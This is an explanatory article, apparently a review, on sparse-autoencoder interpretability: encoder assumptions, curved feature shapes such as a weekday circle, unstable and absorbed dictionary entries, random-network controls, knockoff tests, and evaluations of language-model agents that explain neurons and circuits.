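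Errors in the dictionary also matter less in this kind of work. Once researchers have named a concept, they can check the headlines for it directly, without the dictionary, so even an unreliable dictionary can suggest a good hypothesis.

Peng and colleagues, however, call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have picked it out as the answer, so even a concept as ordinary as surprise can qualify. A dictionary that finds such a concept has solved the problem the first Othello team had, when nobody had thought to try "mine" and "yours", but the concept isn't necessarily one that people lack.

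### What the training rewards

Suppose a layer's activation **x** is a list of *d* numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns it into a longer list **z**, most of which is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from **z**:

**z** = *g*(**Wx** + **b**)

**x̂** = **Dz** + **c**

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each number in **z** belongs to one entry of the dictionary. The encoder computes a score for every entry, and the function *g* sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, which is a column of **D**, by its number in **z** and adds up the results. In the simplest version, *g* is ReLU, and training adjusts **W**, **D**, **b** and **c** to make this loss small:

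‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. Without it, the encoder could produce sparse lists that had nothing to do with the activation. It weights each part of the activation by its size, whether or not later layers use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that, without further assumptions, no training objective of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

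The second term is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ forces more of the numbers to zero. The penalty is used because a large body of text covers a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest scores for each input. Both versions also rely on the assumption, built into the decoder, that the network combines features by adding directions together.

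A dictionary can have a low loss without finding the features that make up the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on data generated from 128 known features. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of them with *K* = 20 but only 23.4% with *K* = 50. Nobody knows the right value of *K* for a language model in advance.

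### How the encoder restricts the concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the choice of *g* also determines which concepts a dictionary can isolate. They treat *g* as a projection, which replaces the list of scores with the nearest list that satisfies some constraint. ReLU requires that no score be negative, and TopK also requires that at most *K* scores be nonzero. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto zeros and ones, so that scores below a threshold become zero and the rest stay unchanged.

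If the scores for three entries are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.5, the results are:

| Encoder | Result | Where an entry is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.9, 0, 0.5 | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 | On one side of a flat boundary | The same |
| TopK, *K* = 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | In wedges where its score is among the *K* highest | Those that lie at different angles and have the same dimension |

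The third column explains the fourth. An entry stands for one concept only if it is active on that concept's examples and little else, so the region where it is active has to match the concept's region. TopK also has a problem with dimension because it allows the same number of entries for every input, while a concept whose examples vary in 30 independent ways needs about 30 entries to rebuild them.

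The test data broke the assumptions. The first dataset consisted of clusters of points on a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could cut off the outer clusters, which were far from the origin, but not the inner ones close to it. A dictionary entry's F1 score is 1 when the entry is active on all of a concept's examples and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries reached 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. TopK dictionaries did only moderately well on both.

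The second dataset had five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when *K* was larger than the cluster's dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries adapted by using more entries for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then built a new version, SpaDE, which learns a set of reference points and activates entries according to how close the activation is to each point. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. This is not surprising, since the team designed SpaDE and these two datasets around the same properties. The tests on two trained networks, a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and the image model DINOv2, are more informative. SpaDE's best entries matched the parts of speech perfectly in the transformer, and in DINOv2 they matched the ten kinds of image better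 than the other dictionaries' best entries did.

These experiments scored dictionary entries against parts of speech and kinds of image, which are human categories. An entry that tracked a real but unfamiliar distinction in the network would have scored badly. The experiments therefore show that different encoders miss different human concepts, but not how well any encoder finds the distinctions the network itself uses.

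Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give exact conditions for when ReLU entries can separate a concept, which they treat as the set of examples it applies to. On a plane, the convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. A single ReLU entry can separate a concept if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all other examples. A group of entries that must all be active together can separate more concepts, namely any whose hull contains no outside examples.

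For example, if the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate Tuesday from the other days, so a single entry can pick it out. The hull of Monday, Wednesday and Friday overlaps the hull of the other four days, so no single entry can pick out those three. But a group of entries can, because each of the other days lies outside the triangle those three form. If an unrelated word were at the centre of the circle, no group of ReLU entries in that plane could cover all seven days without also including that word. These theorems concern whether suitable entries could exist, not whether training would find them.

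### Seven weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle with a sparse dictionary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they argue that some features need two or more dimensions because these features can't be split into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together.

The loss function discourages a dictionary from describing such a feature compactly. Suppose the circle has radius 1. Since the numbers in **z** cannot be negative, one could describe the plane with four entries that point right, left, up and down. Alternatively, each day could have its own entry:

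| Dictionary | Entries needed | Entries active per day, on average | Average sparsity penalty (times λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes, in both directions | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| One entry per day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct all seven days perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If the dictionary has three spare entries, using one entry per day gives the lower loss.

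To put such features back together, Engels and colleagues grouped entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers first recognised these circles by eye. Their statistical tests then ranked the three groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so many other groups scored about as well. The researchers do not know whether those other groups are meaningless or represent something people fail to recognise.

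Seven separate entries suggest that the network adds days with a lookup table, which would need 49 facts, one for each pairing of a day with an offset of one to seven. A circle suggests that the network adds days by rotation. Each day is 360° / 7 ≈ 51.4° from the next, so adding two days means turning by about 103° from any starting day. To test whether the circle affected the answer, Engels and colleagues moved the model's position on it from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

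These models read the day from the circle, but they could then look up the answer in a table. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds ordinary numbers, as it does for months. For two days after Saturday, it computes 6 + 2 = 8 and then converts 8 to Monday. The circle of seven is present where the model reads the name of the day. Where the model combines the day with the number, probes found no such circle until layers 22 to 25, although the model had finished combining them by layer 18. The study covered only this model, so the others may work differently.

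The circle may also mislead people, who tend to draw a smooth curve through seven points on a ring and assume that the places in between mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this assumption in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models by moving an early activation around the ring at a constant speed and measuring the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each of the seven days and large in between, so the output changed in steps.

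Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the ring also represents the time of day. Gupta and colleagues saw these shifts too, but irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most, while a move of the same size in a different direction changed it by one to two hours.

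On this evidence, seven separate entries may fairly describe the states the network uses, but they leave out how the days are arranged. Gupta and colleagues note that part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's tendency to output weekday names. They also note that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so concepts like colour may behave differently.

### Finer curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts with more gradual values, such as temperature, colour and year. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface along which the activations lie. The team distinguishes three ways that a dictionary can represent one:

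- **Capture:** a few entries span the whole shape and are active together at every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each entry covers its own part of the shape and is inactive elsewhere.
- **Dilution:** many entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

The first experiment used artificial data made by mixing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. As *K* increased, TopK dictionaries first shattered the shapes, then captured them best near *K* = 4, and then diluted them. In the second experiment, five kinds of dictionary were trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and the result was mostly dilution. Rebuilding a shape well took many more entries than the shape had dimensions.

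The entries did follow patterns, though. Among their entries for years, most of the dictionaries had some that were active every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. Each of these entries makes sense by itself, but the order of the years is visible only across many of them.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically. The method that Engels and colleagues used can miss them, because entries that point in similar directions need not belong together, and entries that capture a shape may even be at right angles. The team instead measured which entries tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. This recovered the known shapes for temperature and colour, and revealed one that nobody had identified before, which tracks how much error or imprecision a scientific text attributes to a measurement. A dictionary can therefore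 lead researchers to something new, although here it took another layer of analysis to see it. The team considers this regrouping a workaround and warns that it becomes unreliable when entries respond to several concepts.

### How much depends on arbitrary choices

If a dictionary revealed a network's own features, training it again should give the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired up the entries as well as possible and called a pair shared if its members were each other's match in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

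The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries in the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries. Even among nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary will therefore probably miss some features that another run would have found.

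The overlap was higher for ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, and earlier researchers had found more than 90% overlap for small dictionaries trained on GPT-2. Training longer increased the overlap, and adding more entries to the dictionary reduced it.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of this instability is harmless, because two dictionaries can divide the same shape differently. For example, three entries spaced 120° apart are enough to describe every point on a plane. Rotating all three by 60° gives a second dictionary that also describes the whole plane, but each of its entries is 60° from the nearest entry in the first. That is a similarity of only 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose would count none of them as shared. If each dictionary had seven evenly spaced entries, however, no entry could be more than about 26° from its nearest counterpart, and all would count as shared. Different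 divisions of a flat circle can therefore explain only some of the mismatches.

If this explanation is right, the subspaces should be more stable than the entries, and Hu and colleagues cite work in which they were. Engels and colleagues found something similar across layers. The weekday plane from a dictionary trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B worked well when they used it to intervene on layer 6. A plane fitted directly to layer 8, without a dictionary, had almost no effect there. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of the disagreement between random starts comes from different divisions of the same subspace, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

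What a dictionary finds also depends on its size. Paulo and Belrose describe work by Leask and colleagues in which several more specific entries in a larger dictionary replaced one entry in a small dictionary. Leask and colleagues also trained a second dictionary to break down the entries of the first, and found that many entries that seemed basic had parts. It is therefore unclear which size shows the network's real units.

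Chanin and colleagues found a related problem, called absorption. A dictionary may have one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", yet the first may stay inactive on "lion". The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each of length 1, where one means "starts with L" and the other means everything else about lions. Using a separate entry for each direction incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single entry that points along the sum incurs only √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "lion" entry absorbs the first-letter direction. Somebody who examined the "starts with L" entry could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "lion".

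More recent evidence favors dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed set, and that these directions occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no smaller dictionary could then describe the activations exactly without sometimes using at least twice as many entries. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree in a field. If the number of words is limited, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful.

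The theory predicts that small dictionaries find the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Experiments tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries, about 70% of the entries had a match in every larger size. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. General entries that disappeared as dictionary size increased sometimes came back at still larger sizes, which is not predicted by the usual account that features split ever more finely as dictionaries grow.

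These results came from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, so the layers inside a chatbot may behave differently. The dictionaries also all had the same form. If that form leads them to divide a curved shape the same way every time, their entries will recur even if the network uses the shape as a whole. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss the common entries as accidents of training.

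### Naming the entries

A person or a language model names each dictionary entry after reading the texts on which the entry is most active. Researchers often include texts on which the entry is inactive, for contrast, and then test whether the name predicts the entry's activity on other texts. Even if the dictionary's training was neutral, the name is limited to what that person or model can describe.

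Sometimes researchers supply the list of possible names. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder without labels on the image model CLIP, which represents pictures and words in the same space. It then names each dictionary entry with the word from a large vocabulary whose CLIP representation is closest to it. If the vocabulary has no word for what an entry detects, the entry still gets a familiar word.

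Researchers often call an entry polysemantic if it is active on seemingly unrelated inputs, and treat this as a defect. Zhang and colleagues argue that the label depends on human vocabulary, because the inputs may share a property that people have no word for. Researchers who discard such entries because nobody can name them lose the ones most likely to represent something new.

A name that seems to fit can still be wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a name weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of texts that activate the entry. They want the name to predict the entry's activation on unseen texts, especially near misses. An entry named "years" might respond only to years that end in 7, a pattern a reader could easily overlook in a list of examples containing 1947, 1967 and 1987. Tests on networks with random weights have shown that names can also score well when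 there is nothing to find.

Familiar labels can also make a dictionary seem more informative than it is. A reader who sees seven labels from Monday to Sunday already knows their order and may assume that the network represents it too.

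## Controls: what the methods report when there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found a cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity. A typical scan covers about 130,000 points, and a test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will flag about 130 of them when the scan contains only noise. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active points remained. *Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, points out that the study's only message was that researchers should make this correction, although people often cite the study as evidence that brain scans are unreliable.

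In a null control, such as the salmon, researchers run their whole procedure on something that cannot contain what they are looking for, and see whether they get a finding anyway. In interpretability, the usual control is a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of such networks. In one case, Sutter and colleagues used flexible alignment maps to fit an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models.

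### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers pick one explanation from a set of allowed ones because it best answers certain questions about the network, and they do so from a limited sample of data. They should therefore state the questions, the allowed set and the measure of error, report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against specific alternatives. One alternative is that the network's design and its inputs are enough to produce the finding, without any learning. The test has three steps:

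1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Give the network new random weights, apply the same method and record the score. Do this *B* times.
3. Count the random networks that scored at least as high as the trained one. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

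The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model from Google. At every layer, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of this information is already present in the vectors that represent individual words, and random layers preserve it.

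A third experiment used a small Pythia model's representations of place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

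### Saliency maps and a neuron with three meanings

Researchers were using random networks as controls before they began using sparse dictionaries. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's decision. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised an image network one layer at a time, starting from the output. This changed the maps from a basic method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but maps from a popular variant, Guided Backprop, stayed the same even when every weight was random. The Guided Backprop maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

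Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result was partly due to the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the map for a random network may highlight it too, which is also the correct answer. They built tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The basic method also passed, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

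Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used a different control, comparing the ten sentences that most activated a neuron across several datasets. Researchers still label dictionary entries by looking at top-activating sentences. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

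Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for:

- 20 of 25 neurons (80%)
- 27 of 33 random directions (82%)
- 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%)

Annotators were therefore not simply seeing patterns everywhere. But a random direction looked as meaningful as a neuron, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the sentences furthest along any direction likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the collection. A researcher who used only one collection would have formed a hypothesis that was clear and well supported but incomplete.

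### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Early results for sparse dictionaries were better. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that dictionary entries received higher naming scores than the comparison directions, including random ones. But all these directions came from trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of the same models.

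A language model labelled 100 entries from each dictionary in the usual way. For each entry, it then received passages with some words marked and used the label to judge whether those words activated the entry. The naming score measures how well it did this.

| Network | Weights | Word vectors | Naming scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance |
| Randomised | Random | Random or learned | Often similar to the trained network's |
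| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time a word appears | Near chance |

The noise control shows that the method doesn't find good labels for everything. The important difference in a randomised network is that the same word always starts as the same vector. If an activation **x** equals **Dz** for some sparse list **z**, as a dictionary assumes, then a random layer that multiplies **x** by a matrix **W** gives **Wx** = (**WD**)**z**. The directions are new, but **z** is the same, so a dictionary can still find it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments these seemed to preserve the structure or even increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the preservation or the increase matters more.

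In this sense, a random network does contain structure to find. One dictionary entry, from a fully randomised copy of the largest model, was active on the fragment "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". "The fragment Stark" would have been a correct label, although the pattern did not come from training. The language model used for labelling instead described the entry as responding to nouns for people or things that have authority over something. The error was in this label, which proposed a more interesting pattern than the real one the dictionary had found.

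Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, because most entries responded to only one word or a few. Some entries in trained networks had accurate labels even though they were active on many different words, whereas in random networks labels got worse as the spread increased.

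Even naming scores sometimes differ between trained and random networks. They were lower for random copies of the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept need not be rare, but Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because most words and topics are rare, so text is already sparse before any network processes it.

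### Random dictionaries on a trained network

The opposite control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested ordinary dictionaries on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

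The team then trained dictionaries with 73,728 entries on the language model Gemma 2 2B and restricted some of them. In one version, each entry's direction could move only slightly from its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Another version fixed the directions completely. A third fixed the encoder, which determines which inputs activate each entry, apart from its thresholds. These are the results for one type of dictionary:

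| Dictionary | Variance explained | Recognising a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second measure is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best entry to recognise a property such as sentiment or programming language. Guessing would score 0.50. For the third measure, the researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

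Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones. In their headline comparisons, restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different restricted dictionaries. Across several models and layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on variance explained. Training clearly has an effect, but it makes only a small difference to the usual scores.

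Some of the restricted dictionaries are also less random than they seem. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts feature therefore meets the required similarity of 0.8 to its start, yet has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. When the team raised the requirement to 0.95, which allows a similarity to the feature of only about 0.31, the scores fell to 0.64 for concepts and 0.68 for editing. This partial alignment with features therefore explains at most part of the result.

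The encoder affects labels more than the directions do, because a label describes when an entry is active, and the encoder determines that. The dictionary with nearly random directions but a freely trained encoder had an average naming score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7. That is much worse, but it still means many entries got plausible labels even though their activity depends on a random direction. This fits the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that random directions in a trained network pick out groups of similar texts.

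The experiments also suggest that dictionaries trained from different random starts contain different entries because a dictionary can explain most of the variance with directions close to their starting values. One dictionary explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved, and 86% at the end.

### How much a good score is worth

A method fails a control when it produces convincing proposals whether or not the network has learned anything to explain, so being convincing is hardly evidence for a proposal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of a dictionary's entries track something the network learned, and 90% of those receive a label that passes the naming test. If 85% of the other entries pass too, the chance that a passing entry tracks something learned is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or 51%. If only 10% of the others pass, it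 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

The failure is not evidence against the proposal either. In the example, the chance is still 51%, no lower than before the test. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models. Rejecting a particular label requires testing that label.

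How much this matters depends on how the source is used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A source that yields hypotheses too readily mostly wastes researchers' time if they test those hypotheses by some other means, but it does more damage if the naming score is the only test.

Passing a control doesn't single out an explanation either. The paper gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing just one of the units, whichever it is, reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Comparing the network with random ones cannot settle which circuit is right, but intervening on the units can. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which rules out the circuit that omits that unit and so leaves only the circuit with both.

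### Testing entries against fake copies

A dictionary can also produce false findings, as the salmon scan did, because some of its tens of thousands of entries will match almost any property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every entry a fake copy. The copies vary together as the real entries do, but add no information about the property.

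The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 entries in a dictionary for Pythia 70M. A classifier had to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative, using the real entries and the copies together. Each entry's score *W* is the size of the weight the classifier gave it minus the size of the weight it gave the copy. An entry unrelated to sentiment is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large losses indicates how many large wins are luck. The method chooses the smallest threshold *t* for which

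(1 + number of entries with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of entries with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 entries reached it. At most 11 entries lost by 0.158 or more, since 12 such losses would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

The procedure is meant to keep false discoveries to at most 10% of the selected entries, on average over many repetitions. Whether it does depends on how well the copies imitate the real entries. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, although the activity of dictionary entries is never negative and often exactly zero. The paper also describes the other 75% of entries as noise or spurious correlations, but not being selected doesn't show that. An entry that reliably detects dates would fail a test about sentiment, and a cautious test will miss some entries that do carry information about sentiment.

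Even a correctly selected entry may have little influence on the model's answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that observed activations generally do not determine the effects of an intervention, and note that knockoffs do not test these effects. In an example they picked after their main analysis, they gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the entry that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the entry ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

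They then compared two ways to predict whether switching off a dictionary entry would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Across four model-dictionary pairs, predictions from probes were right 17% to 35% of the time. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a tiny change in an activation, were right 91% to 97% of the time.

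## Tests of language-model agents that explain circuits and features

A label can pass a naming test even when it describes nothing the network has learned, so it needs other tests too. People cannot run these by hand for a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. Researchers have therefore begun to let language models design and run the experiments as well as write the labels. An agent can try far more ideas than a person, which might widen the range of explanations. But people wrote most of the papers it learned from and built the tools it uses, so it may mostly repeat their ideas.

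### From naming neurons to running experiments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, prompted GPT-4 with texts that activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation of that neuron. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting, and there were many interesting neurons that it did not explain well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked these explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the causal role the explanations implied.

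GPT-4 could not test its explanations, because it was given a fixed set of examples and answered once. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let it choose its own inputs. They built more than 2,000 small functions whose behavior was known. One returns a country's capital, but "undefined" for countries in South America. Others imitate a neuron by scoring how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. When the concept was road transport, the agent tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". Only "car" scored highly, so it tried other vehicles until it identified the concept.

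The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It succeeded on 56% of the hidden-concept tests, compared with about 33% for guessing. When the researchers gave it ten words to start with, two of them related to the concept, its score rose to 89%. Without these words, it tended to begin with simple ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. GPT-4 can describe arachnids, so the right answer was in its hypothesis space, but its search often failed to find it.

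The agent could also misread good data. In one example, it tested a numerical function at every whole number from −50 to 50. The output was 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but the agent reported that the drop happened between −6 and 0.

MAIA, a later agent from some of the same researchers, studies image networks and can generate or edit images to test a hypothesis. MIT CSAIL acknowledges in *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis or draws conclusions from too little evidence. To reduce confirmation bias, the team had a separate copy of the language model summarise the experimental results.

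### Six published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits that people had already located and explained. The best known is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Others predict the last letter of an acronym or recall which object is in which box. Most of the circuits' parts are attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one.

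The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one part at a time with three experimental tools:

- **Attention patterns** show which earlier words a head reads from.
- **The logit lens** shows which next words a part's output favours.
- **Activation patching** replaces a part's output with its output on a different sentence.

In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to tell them apart. When it had explained every part, Claude grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit.

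As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same tools and had it explain each part in one pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per analysis, but did not consistently beat this baseline. Both produced explanations reasonably close to the published ones.

Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison undervalues the agent because it scores only the final explanation. The agent tried sentences in which people talked instead of giving things, and others in which companies replaced people. It reported that one head in the indirect object circuit works for people's names but not for companies. The baseline could not have found this, but the finding did not raise the agent's score.

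Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", which reads from the word (or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. Several heads in the circuit that recalls the contents of boxes also did not fit their published role. An agent that described such heads accurately would lose marks.

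### Remembering and guessing

The agent could also have matched the published explanations without learning anything from its experiments. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit, it listed the heads by number and gave their roles. It correctly placed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and wrongly added two more to one of them. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

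This was hard to notice from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. It also made mistakes about the circuit even though it could recite the answer.

On the box task, Claude denied knowing the published circuit, but it guessed a procedure broadly like the one researchers had found. Anyone who sees the sentence "Box F contains the" can work out that the model must find the right box and fetch its contents. Because such a guess does not require remembering a particular paper, testing on unpublished circuits would not be enough to prevent it.

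To see how much the agent depended on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results for the indirect object circuit. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent sees the real data at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the baseline. If Claude had been recalling the circuit from memory, noise should have made little difference. The stable scores at lower noise levels could mean either that Claude relied on memory or that it could still see the pattern in the data.

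The experiment shows that the evidence affected which explanation Claude chose, but it doesn't show where the candidate explanations came from. Someone who remembers six possible roles for an attention head can use real data to pick one, and will do badly when the data are pure noise.

### A score without an answer key

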